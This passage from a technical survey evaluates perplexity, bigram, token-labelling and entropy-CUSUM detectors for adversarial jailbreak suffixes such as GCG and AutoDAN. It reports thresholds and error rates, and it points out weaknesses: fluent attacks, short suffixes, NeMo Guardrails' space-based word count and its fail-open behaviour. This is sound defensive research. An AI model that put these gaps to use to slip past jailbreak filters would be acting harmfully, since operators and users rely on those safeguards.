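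They tested four base models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and measured how much of the difference came from the pivotal tokens. In a check where a single real word distinguished strings of nonsense words, that word accounted for most of the difference. In the sentence pairs on pronoun agreement and on whether a noun is a living thing, the pivotal tokens explained at most half. They explained the most in pairs about ambiguous sentences, sometimes the whole difference. In pairs about stereotypes, the full stop at the end of the sentence also contributed. Models could often choose the right sentence even when the difference wasn't concentrated on the expected tokens.

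Prins and colleagues infer that models rely on cues other than the expected linguistic ones. They may be right, but their standard seems too strict. Changing a word should also change the loss on the words after it, so some of the difference would appear there even if the model had reacted to the right word. The study also concerns grammar and meaning in very short texts, and does not test whether loss picks out new content in a user's prompt.

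Lazaridou and colleagues tested that more directly with news data. They identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were absent from the training data or much rarer there than in the test articles. The older model's perplexity on the first occurrence of such a word in an article was 695, compared with 22 for all words. On the second occurrence, it fell to 76 if the first was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word.

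The high loss therefore fell on the new words, but they made up less than 1% of the text. The model's perplexity also rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, but common nouns contributed most to the overall rise because they were much more frequent.

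## Perplexity filters against adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request the model would otherwise refuse. Filtering out these strings is easier than the detection tasks described so far, because the filter only has to detect text that almost nobody would write, rather than a new topic or an unfamiliar kind of document.

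The best-known search program is GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. They showed that a suffix found with an open model could also work on commercial assistants such as ChatGPT. A typical suffix mixes fragments of words from several languages with stray brackets and scraps of code. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that no human checks a model's inputs, so attackers gain little from making a suffix look innocent. The early programs searched only for strings that made the model comply, and since nearly all possible strings of 20 tokens are meaningless, the ones they found usually were too.

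Meaningless text should have a high token loss under almost any language model, so plain perplexity should detect it, even though a likelihood ratio can miss it.

### GPT-2 scores and prompt length

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to produce 1,407 attack prompts from 67 harmful requests and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. The exceptions included prompts that still ended in GCG's starting suffix, 20 exclamation marks. These scored below 18, another case of repetition making odd text look ordinary. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these prompts because the starting suffix did not work as an attack. All the remaining prompts scored above 200.

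For comparison, they scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections, including reading-comprehension questions, coding requests and people's messages to GPT-4. Prompts in correct English generally had low perplexity, but some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. The highest scores tended to come from single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no perplexity score, presumably because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from.

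They compared detectors by their F2 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + A)

C is the number of attacks caught, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms, so a missed attack counts as much as four false alarms. The best single perplexity threshold was 997, which the researchers rounded to 1,000. They also trained a classifier on the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens, using LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees.

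The test set contained 359 machine-made attacks, 23 jailbreak prompts written by people and about 26,000 harmless prompts. The numbers marked "about" below are inferred from the published F2 scores.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made attacks only | Machine-made attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | nearly all | about 250 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | about 335 | about 50 |
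| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | about 1 |

A perplexity threshold of 400 wrongly flags only about 1% of the harmless prompts, but about two in five flagged prompts are still harmless. Taking length into account removes nearly all of these errors because an attack prompt contains a whole request as well as the suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity are only a few words long. A five-token prompt with a perplexity of 3,000 is probably a fragment of a conversation, whereas a 50-token prompt with the same perplexity is much more likely to be an attack.

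The classifier would probably perform worse in deployment. One program, run with its default settings, generated all the machine-made attacks from only 67 requests. Many test prompts therefore probably shared a request with training prompts. Trained on this data, the classifier could misclassify a shorter suffix or a long, harmless prompt full of code.

The classifier missed all 23 jailbreak prompts written by people, which the scores for machine-made attacks do not include. These prompts were in ordinary language, and their perplexity was similar to that of harmless text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports the same weakness against fluent attacks, with a perplexity detector that flagged none of 3,000 records.

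### A threshold from plain harmful requests

Jain and colleagues measured perplexity with the same model that the filter protected. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English with no suffix attached. The filter is meant to catch only prompts that a suffix pushes above this threshold, so it passes every AdvBench request and leaves the model to refuse it.

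In tests on five open chat models with 20-token GCG suffixes, a global filter, which scores the whole prompt, caught every attacked prompt on four models and let 1% through on the fifth, ChatGLM-6B. A windowed filter, which scores stretches of 10 tokens and uses the highest score, caught them all on all five. Without a filter, the suffixes worked in only 4% of cases on ChatGLM and 12% on MPT, compared with 79% on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco, so some of the attacks would have failed anyway.

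The table shows the percentage of ordinary instructions that each filter wrongly flagged. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

| Protected model | Global filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06 | 14.78 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Guanaco | 5.71 | 16.15 |
| ChatGLM | 4.35 | 2.48 |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58 | 7.08 |
| Average | 6.29 | 8.87 |

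On average, 93.7% of ordinary instructions passed the global filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues round the share of harmless prompts rejected to one in ten and call it "untenable". AdvBench's requests are mostly single sentences asking for something harmful, while AlpacaEval's instructions are more varied, so it isn't surprising that some AlpacaEval instructions exceed the highest perplexity in AdvBench.

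### Why windows help

Averaging over a long prompt can hide a suffix. Suppose a prompt has 480 ordinary tokens with a loss of 2.5 nats each, followed by a 20-token suffix with a loss of 8 nats per token. The mean loss is

(480 × 2.5 + 20 × 8) / 500 = 2.72 nats

The suffix raises the global perplexity only from 12.2 to 15.2, well within the range of ordinary prose, but a window inside the suffix has a mean loss of 8 nats and a perplexity of about 2,980.

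The global filter did almost as well as the windowed one in the AdvBench test because the requests were short. A 15-token request with a mean loss of 3.5 nats has a perplexity of 33, and adding the same suffix raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 430. Windows matter more when the attacker hides the suffix in a long document or the operator scores a long system prompt along with the user's message.

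The position of the windows also matters. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into consecutive chunks of 10 tokens. A 20-token suffix fills at least one chunk wherever it starts. A 10-token suffix can straddle two chunks, and if each contains five suffix tokens and five ordinary ones, the mean loss in both is 5.25 nats and the perplexity is 191. Overlapping windows that start at every token avoid this problem, and they need almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the token losses.

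In a harder test, the search also optimized the suffix for low perplexity. Jain and colleagues compared windows of 2 to 20 tokens on suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and a window of 10 worked best on average. Windows much longer than the suffix dilute its perplexity with ordinary text, and very short ones flag any odd word. Other detectors label individual tokens, so they don't need a window length.

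Windows can also cause false alarms. An average over 10 tokens varies more than an average over 500. If the losses of single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.95 nats for 10 tokens and 0.13 nats for 500. One web address or part number can therefore dominate the average in a short window. The filter also uses the highest window score, so longer prompts have more chances to exceed the threshold. If each harmless window independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, a prompt with 50 windows has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, and one with 500 windows has a 39% chance. An operator who sets the threshold on short prompts may therefore flag many long ones.

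### Where to set the threshold

If a filter's threshold is the highest score in a collection of prompts, one oddly worded request can raise it enough to let many attacks through. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of defences against jailbreaks, set the threshold this way, with Llama 2 7B as the reference model and the harmful requests in JailbreakBench as the collection. The filter let through 62% of prompts with a GCG suffix and reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 13% to 10%.

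The same filter had the lowest false-positive rate of the 13 defences that *SoK* ranked. A very high threshold could explain both results. The reference model and the suffixes also differed from those in the AdvBench test, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. A published detection rate therefore means little without its threshold and false-positive rate.

One alternative is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate and find the threshold that gives that rate on harmless text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. An indirect prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that the model retrieves, such as an email. They scored only the retrieved email, since an attacker could control only that part, and set the threshold using harmless emails. The attack used a search method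 called Beam Search, which also produces unreadable strings.

| Target of the attack | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with strings made for Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

The filter worked best with a window of 20 tokens, detecting 81% of attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. As expected, it did badly against attacks written in readable language.

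These detection rates are lower than the near-perfect ones on AdvBench, but the false-positive rates are much lower too. The results are more useful to an operator because the operator can decide in advance how many harmless emails to block. The true false-positive rate can be above zero even when the measured rate is 0%. If it were 0.3%, a test on 1,000 harmless emails would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

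Emails are also fairly uniform, so a threshold set on them should be more reliable than one set on the changing mix of prompts a general assistant receives.

### The choice of reference model

The operator doesn't need a second model if the protected model scores its own prompts. Shi and colleagues note that a careful implementation might add no computation, because the model produces the required probabilities in normal use. But each model needs its own threshold. Even when Jain and colleagues applied the same rule to every model, the windowed filter's false-positive rate ranged from 2.48% on ChatGLM to 16.15% on Guanaco. Replacing the assistant with a newer version could change the rate by as much, so the operator would have to set the threshold again.

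GPT-2 avoids this problem because it stays the same when the assistant changes. It is also small, so running it in front of a much larger model takes little extra compute. But it is an old model trained mainly on English web pages, so it predicts code and languages other than English badly. A stronger reference model should assign lower losses to legitimate text of these kinds, while random tokens would remain hard to predict. Broad knowledge should help a gibberish filter because ordinary text from any domain is supposed to pass, although the distillation experiments suggested that a better general model can be worse at detecting text from outside a narrow domain.

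Another option is to dispense with a neural network and count words. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) computes perplexity from the frequency of token pairs, called bigrams, in a trillion tokens of Dolma, the public corpus that Haller and colleagues used to check perplexity against counts. In its simplest form, the probability that token b follows token a is

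p(b | a) = count(ab) / count(a)

If "New" appears a million times in a corpus and "York" follows it 200,000 times, "York" has a probability of 0.2 after "New" and a loss of 1.61 nats. A word that followed "New" only once would have a loss of 13.8 nats. In practice, the formula needs an adjustment so that pairs absent from the corpus do not get a probability of zero.

The filter averages these losses over windows of eight tokens. Its threshold is a perplexity of 38,276 (a mean loss of 10.55 nats), which lets 99.9% of real text through. This threshold is far higher than those for GPT-2 because a bigram model predicts each token from only the one before it. The bigram model's scores correlate with Llama 2's perplexity and are generally higher.

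Bigram perplexity is the same for every protected model, so it allows a fair comparison of attacks on different models. It is also easy to inspect, because when the filter flags a window, the operator can look up which token pairs were rare in the corpus. A neural network's probabilities come with no such explanation.

A bigram model also handles repetition better. In an earlier example, ten copies of a random 20-token string had a perplexity of 2.4, because the language model could copy the later ones from the first. A bigram model can't do that because it uses only the previous token to predict the next. Each copy contains the same rare pairs, so the perplexity stays near its original value of 3,000. The same limitation raises the perplexity of some legitimate text. If a long document uses an unusual technical term fifty times, a language model's loss on the term soon falls, but the bigram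 model's loss stays high every time.

Counting pairs of adjacent tokens is closer to measuring familiarity than neural perplexity is, because the counts come directly from a corpus. But it measures only whether those tokens have appeared together, and a new and dangerous request can consist entirely of common pairs.

### The filter in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks around a language model, includes an optional perplexity filter that uses GPT-2 Large as its reference model. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the filter as a cheaper and faster alternative to asking a language model whether each input is safe. When the filter runs in a local container, its average response time is 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*.

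One of the library's two checks measures perplexity at the beginning and end of the input, where an attacker is most likely to attach a string. It blocks the input if either score is above 1,845.65. The check applies only to inputs of more than 20 words, which exempts the short messages that Alon and Kamfonas had trouble with. It counts words by splitting the input at spaces, so a short request followed by a suffix with few spaces might escape the check.

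NVIDIA reports that this check detects 49 of 50 GCG attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. The detection rate is weak evidence because the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so it was bound to catch nearly all of them. The false-positive rate is better evidence, but the harmless prompts came from a few public collections and may not resemble a particular company's traffic.

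The other check divides the length of the input by its perplexity and blocks the input if the result is above 89.79. It therefore targets long, fluent text rather than gibberish. An input of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is blocked, while an input of the same length with a perplexity of 200 scores 10 and passes. Jailbreaks written by people are typically long and fluent, but so are careful instructions from developers. The check detects 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.44% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA inspected the false positives and found that many resembled system prompts.

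Both checks also fail open, meaning that the library lets requests through if the server that runs the checks is unavailable. The library logs the failure but returns no error to the caller, so an operator who doesn't monitor the log may wrongly believe the filter is working.

The documentation shows that the filter is available in a product, but NVIDIA gives no figures for how many applications use it or how often it blocks real users.

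### False alarms when attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are. If a is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = ad / [ad + (1 − a)f]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks. If the windowed filter catches all 100, as it did in the AdvBench test, and wrongly flags 8.87% of the 9,900 harmless prompts, it raises about 878 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten is correct. The table applies the same calculation to NVIDIA's two checks, and then to a case with 100 attacks among a million prompts.

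| Filter | False alarms in 10,000 | Alarms correct | False alarms in 1 million | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed, average of five models | 878 | 10% | 88,691 | 0.1% |
| NVIDIA, length and perplexity | 737 | 4% | 74,393 | 0.04% |
| NVIDIA, beginning and end | 4 | 96% | 400 | 20% |

The first and last rows of the table assume that every attack uses a gibberish suffix. When one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, even the best check has four false alarms out of every five. For half its alarms to be correct at that attack rate, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Measuring a rate that low requires many harmless prompts, because a sample of 10,000 would produce only one false alarm on average.

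The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. If it refuses them, the windowed filter blocks 878 harmless prompts to stop 100 attacks. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead, or using the alarms to help identify malicious users. In the first example, a second check that takes more compute would examine 978 prompts instead of 10,000, and 10% of them would be attacks instead of 1%. Most harmless users whose prompts were flagged would then notice only a delay. The burden of false alarms would fall mainly on the operator, so the filter can still be worth running even though nine in ten of the prompts it flags are harmless.

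A possible second check is to have another model paraphrase the prompt. The paraphrase usually keeps the request but loses the exact tokens that made the suffix work. On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. Paraphrasing can also make answers to harmless prompts worse, which is a good reason to paraphrase only flagged prompts.

### Who gets flagged

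False alarms mostly affect people whose normal writing is hard for the reference model to predict. At the bigram filter's threshold, rejection rates for harmless text differed widely across four languages.

| Language | Text rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Chinese | 0% |

The average false-positive rate over all users can hide much higher rates for some languages. If 98% of prompts are in English and 2% are in Finnish, the overall rate is under 1.7%, but the Finnish prompts account for 82% of the false alarms. If errors are independent, a German speaker who sends ten prompts has about a 97% chance of having at least one rejected.

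The 0% rate for Chinese probably reflects the tokeniser more than familiarity. If the tokeniser splits Chinese text into single characters or bytes, many of the resulting pairs will be common even in a mostly English corpus. German and Finnish words break into longer fragments of the Latin alphabet, whose combinations may be rare in English. In the *SoK* tests, the filter based on Llama 2 also passed all 315 harmful prompts written in Bengali. This fits the prediction that text in an unfamiliar script can have low perplexity when the tokeniser cuts it into very small pieces. A filter that never flags a language may also miss gibberish written in its script.

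Shi and colleagues expect code, web addresses and mathematics to cause false alarms. NVIDIA intends its checks for English only and warns that both will produce significantly more false alarms on code and non-English text. This restriction may be acceptable for a customer-service assistant that receives short questions in English, but it would exclude much of a coding assistant's normal traffic.

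An operator could use harmless examples to set a separate threshold for each language and for code. This would spread false alarms more evenly, but categories with less predictable text would need higher thresholds, and a suffix full of brackets and code fragments might then pass as a programming question.

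## Finding the surprising stretch inside a prompt

A windowed filter works best when its windows are about as long as the suffix, but the operator has to choose the window length without knowing what an attacker will send. Detectors that use the whole sequence of token scores avoid this choice. They can also estimate where the suffix starts, so an operator could remove it and keep the rest of the prompt.

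### Labelling every token

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each token is either ordinary text or part of an attack. An ordinary token has the probability a language model gave it, p₀,ᵢ, while an attack token has probability p₁ = 1/N, where N is the number of printable tokens in the vocabulary. The search programs that generate attacks don't pick tokens uniformly at random, but the true distribution of their output is too complicated to write down.

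Comparing the two probabilities separately for each token works poorly, because ordinary text contains rare words and suffixes contain some common ones. Hu and colleagues therefore add a penalty wherever neighbouring tokens have different labels. Let cᵢ be 1 if token i has the label "adversarial" and 0 if it has the label "ordinary". The method chooses the labels that minimise

cost = −Σ [(1 − cᵢ) ln p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ ln p₁] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

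The first sum is the total loss of the prompt, with each token scored under the source its label implies. λ is the penalty for each change of label between neighbouring tokens, and μ is the penalty for each adversarial label. The default values are λ = 20 and μ = −1, so each adversarial label lowers the objective by 1. With λ at zero, each token's label would depend only on its own loss. With a very large λ, all tokens would have the same label, and the method would reduce to a threshold on the perplexity of the whole prompt.

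Suppose there are 20,000 printable tokens. The loss under the uniform distribution is ln 20,000, or 9.9 nats, and the discount lowers the break-even point to 8.9 nats. A 20-token suffix with a mean loss of 11 nats is 2.1 nats per token above that point, so labelling it adversarial saves about 42 nats. The method marks the suffix because the label changes only once, at its start, which adds a penalty of just 20. A common word inside the suffix with a loss of 3 nats keeps the adversarial label, because changing it would save 5.9 nats but add two label changes with a total penalty of 40. For the same reason, a rare surname with a loss of 14 nats in the middle of an ordinary request keeps the ordinary label. A five-token suffix with a mean loss of 11 nats would go unmarked, since marking it saves only about 10 nats, less than the penalty of 20.

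The first token has no context, and the method often flagged it by mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore set its two probabilities equal, so its loss has no effect on the labels.

A prompt of 50 tokens has more than 10¹⁵ possible labellings, but dynamic programming finds the best one without trying them all. Let aᵢ = ln p₀,ᵢ − ln p₁ + μ, the extra cost of calling token i adversarial. Let Dᵢ(c) be the lowest extra cost of labelling the first i tokens if token i has label c. Then

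Dᵢ(c) = aᵢc + min over b of [Dᵢ₋₁(b) + λ|c − b|]

where b is the label of the previous token. At each token, the algorithm compares two ways of reaching each of two labels. At the end of the prompt, it takes the cheaper label and traces the choices back to the start. The running time is proportional to the length of the prompt.

A probabilistic version gives each labelling a probability proportional to exp(−cost), and a similar pass through the prompt adds these up. This gives the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. The probability of no adversarial tokens was 0.99997 for a plain request to plan a theft from a charity, and 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸ for the same request with a GCG suffix. These figures are not error rates, because they depend on the assumption that attacks are uniformly random text.

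### Results on GCG suffixes

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. Both versions classified every prompt correctly with the smallest GPT-2 and with seven larger models from the GPT-2 and Llama 2 families.

Finding the exact tokens was a little harder. The cost-minimising version marked 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked were adversarial, for an F1 score of 0.94. F1 is like F2 but weights misses and false alarms equally. Choosing λ and μ separately for each model raised F1 to 0.98 with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.999 with Llama 2 13B, but the paper doesn't describe using separate data to choose them. The smallest GPT-2 needs less than a gigabyte of memory and can run on an ordinary processor.

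The perfect classification of prompts is weak evidence that the filter rarely raises false alarms. The prompts without suffixes were plain English requests, so the test included none of the code, Finnish or one-word messages that cause false alarms in other perplexity filters. Even for plain English requests, 107 prompts are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 2%.

The cost function is in effect a likelihood ratio that uses random text as the alternative to ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues criticised random text as a model of foreign text written by people, but it suits GCG suffixes well. The method fails when the suffix is fluent. If every token in the suffix has a loss of about 4 nats, each adversarial label adds about 5 nats to the cost in the example above, so the method labels the whole suffix ordinary, however long it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may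 need revising if attackers generate their strings differently.

### Accumulating small rises in entropy

The AutoDAN attack builds a suffix from left to right, choosing each token both to make the model comply and to keep the text readable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, designed a detector for such suffixes. It uses next-token entropy, which is the expected loss on the next token under the model's own predictions. They suggest that when entropy is high, an attacker can choose from more tokens that would keep the text fluent. A suffix could then have normal perplexity but keep entropy slightly raised throughout.

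To define "raised", the detector uses the operator's system prompt, which stays the same from one request to the next. It takes the entropies H over the system prompt and computes

m = median(H)

s = 1.4826 × median(|H − m|)

The second median is the median absolute deviation, and the factor 1.4826 makes s equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The detector then standardises the entropy at each position t in the user's text and adds it to a running total:

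Zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / s

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), with W₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. This is the CUSUM test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. The constant k is subtracted at every step to make the test less sensitive, and the main experiments set it to zero. Because W can't go below zero, a long calm stretch can't offset a later rise. The estimated start of the suffix is the token after W was last zero.

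Suppose a very short system prompt has entropies of 0.90, 1.33, 2.00, 2.50 and 5.80 nats. The median is 2.00, the median absolute deviation is 0.67 and s is about 1.0. The mean and standard deviation would be 2.5 and 1.9, mostly because of the last token, which is why the detector uses medians. Now suppose the user's text has ten tokens, the suffix starts at the sixth and h is 4:

| Token | Entropy | Z | W |
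|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 6.2 |

The highest entropy is at token 2, in the harmless part, but the total falls back to zero by token 5. The alarm comes at token 9, and the last point where the total was zero correctly places the start of the suffix at token 6.

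Real thresholds are much higher. In an example using Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the alarm threshold at 43.9. A suffix that raises entropy by one standardised unit per token would need 44 tokens to reach it, and a 20-token suffix would have to average 2.2 units per token. The total rises abruptly with gibberish suffixes from GCG and more gradually with fluent ones.

Long prompts are a problem for this detector, as they are for windowed filters. With k at zero, random variation alone can carry the total far from zero. If entropies in harmless prompts varied independently around the baseline with a standard deviation of one unit, the total would reach 43.9 in fewer than 0.5% of 200-token prompts but in about a third of 1,000-token prompts. Real entropies depend strongly on their neighbours, which could make large totals even more common.

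### A benchmark matched on perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested six chat models, each on 1,012 attacked prompts and 1,012 harmless ones. Each attacked prompt was a harmful request with a suffix from one of five programs: 200 from GCG, 200 from AutoDAN, 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA. AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write suffixes. BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA search for them, and AutoDAN-HGA does so by recombining its best candidates.

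The harmless prompts came from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and OpenOrca, a collection of instructions. For each model, the researchers sampled them so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts. They then compared three detectors, using the window size that gave the best F1 for each model:

| Protected model | Global perplexity, AUROC | Best window, AUROC | Entropy CUSUM, AUROC | Best window, F1 | Entropy CUSUM, F1 |
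|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Global perplexity performs near chance because the researchers picked harmless prompts with the same perplexities as the fluent attacks. The column therefore can't show how well a global filter would do on real traffic. The matching does make the other columns more informative, because neither windows nor CUSUM could succeed just by detecting prompts with high overall perplexity.

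The baseline for the F1 scores is 0.67, which is what flagging every prompt gives on a set that is half attacks. Global perplexity also scored 0.67 on all six models.

CUSUM was clearly better than windows on the two Llama models. On Vicuna 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, it led by at most 0.03 in F1, while the standard deviation of its F1 across the five test subsets was 0.11 and 0.08. Matching on perplexity also doesn't control for length. A suffix makes a prompt longer, which gives a running total more chances to get high, so part of CUSUM's advantage might come from length. Setting k to −0.5, which adds half a unit for every token, raised CUSUM's F1 on all six models. This is consistent with length helping, but the gain could also come from the extra sensitivity catching weak attacks.

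The false-positive rate is too high for blocking prompts outright. On a smaller, separately built set with the same kind of matching, CUSUM caught 84% of attacks and wrongly flagged 29% of harmless prompts, while windows of 15 tokens caught 82% and wrongly flagged 37%. The thresholds used maximised F1. An operator could choose stricter ones to flag fewer harmless prompts, but would miss more attacks.

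Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested harmless prompts that were harder to predict than the attacks, sampling them to match three times the attacks' perplexity. The average AUROC across the six models fell from 0.833 to 0.804 for windows and rose from 0.870 to 0.884 for CUSUM. They reset the thresholds for each condition, so the F1 scores don't measure how well a fixed threshold would work as traffic changed.

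CUSUM's alarms were also better placed. With Llama 2 7B, every attack it flagged had alarms only inside the suffix. These attacks made up 79.6% of the prompts it flagged, and the other 20.4% were harmless. With windows, between 17.0% and 46.3% of flagged prompts had alarms only inside the suffix, depending on the window size. This comparison is a little unfair to long windows, since a window that overlaps the start of the suffix by a few tokens counts as misplaced. An alarm inside the suffix also doesn't show how accurately the detector located the suffix's first token.

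### Combining scores and choosing a score

The paper's title emphasises entropy, but its own comparison suggests that accumulation is more important. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran both methods on both scores with Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Token loss, F1 | Entropy, F1 | Token loss, AUROC | Entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

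Switching from the highest single token to CUSUM raised F1 by 0.14 for token loss and 0.12 for entropy. Switching from entropy to token loss under CUSUM raised it by only 0.06. Even the best window for token loss, with an F1 of 0.737, did not match CUSUM.

The best detector in this test used the same token losses as a perplexity filter, but added them up in order instead of averaging them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still prefer entropy because, they argue, the system prompt provides a baseline for entropy but not for token loss. This reason seems weak, since the model also gives each system prompt token a loss, and the median of those losses could serve as a baseline. The comparison covers only one model, so token loss may not do best on others.

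In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) also found that the order of the scores carried information that averages lost. They computed next-token entropy at several depths inside three open models, using each layer's internal state to predict the next token. The mean and variance of these entropies separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly. Kendall's rank correlation between entropy and position, which measures whether entropy tends to rise or fall through the prompt, separated them better. It worked best in the middle layers and less well in the last layer, which produces the model's actual predictions.

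Nikolenko and colleagues found that entropy tended to fall through harmful prompts in the Llama and Qwen models but rise in Gemma, so their results don't support a general rule that attacks raise entropy. Harmless prompts were harder to distinguish from harmful ones when they were written in the same style, so the trend may partly reflect how people phrase harmful requests. The researchers call their work a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

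### Screening prompts for a safety classifier

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested their detector as a first check before Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The system treats prompts whose highest total stays below a threshold as harmless and sends only the rest to Llama Guard. This can save a lot of time because Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt on a high-end GPU, while computing the entropies adds almost no work to the protected model's normal processing.

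They tried this on 17,297 prompts, of which 724, or 4.2%, had adversarial suffixes. The table shows the share of Llama Guard calls that each gate avoided:

| Gate | First version of Llama Guard | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy CUSUM | 42.2% | 33.8% |
| Best window | 18.2% | 13.5% |
| Global perplexity | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These figures are for the threshold that saved the most calls among those that tied for the best F1 at two decimal places. CUSUM saved 22.3% and 16.7% of calls at the threshold with the highest exact F1. Global perplexity did badly partly because the harmless prompts again had perplexities matched to three times those of the attacks.

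The system flags a prompt only if CUSUM and Llama Guard both flag it, so the gate can lower the number of attacks caught but can't raise it. With the first version of Llama Guard, the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, meaning about 20 more attacks were missed. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that were attacks, rose from 77% to 81%, which kept F1 steady.

The gate could miss more harmful requests in real use than it did in the test. Every attack in the test had a suffix, but a real safety classifier also has to catch harmful requests without one, and the gate could let many of those skip the only check able to recognise them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the 4.2% to resemble the share of toxic and unsafe inputs in real logs, but inputs with machine-made suffixes are probably a small part of that share.

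### New attacks and new conditions

CUSUM's advantage over windows disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one attack program at a time, set the threshold using the others, and tested on the one left out. With k at zero, CUSUM's mean F1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.49 across three versions of this test, while the best windows ranged from 0.47 to 0.51. The scores were low partly because harmless prompts far outnumbered the attacks from any single program. But an operator will often face a program that wasn't used to set the threshold, and there is little reason to prefer CUSUM in that case.

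All six protected models are from 2023 and 2024 and have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the size of the entropy shift in current models is unknown. All the attacks were suffixes added to a user's message. The detector might behave differently if the attack came first or sat inside a retrieved document, where the surrounding text could have its own shifts in entropy. Entropy can also shift in a harmless message, such as an English question followed by a pasted page in another language. The smaller test set excludes Swahili and Finnish to avoid extreme effects of tokenisation, but people writing in those languages may be among the most likely to trigger false alarms.

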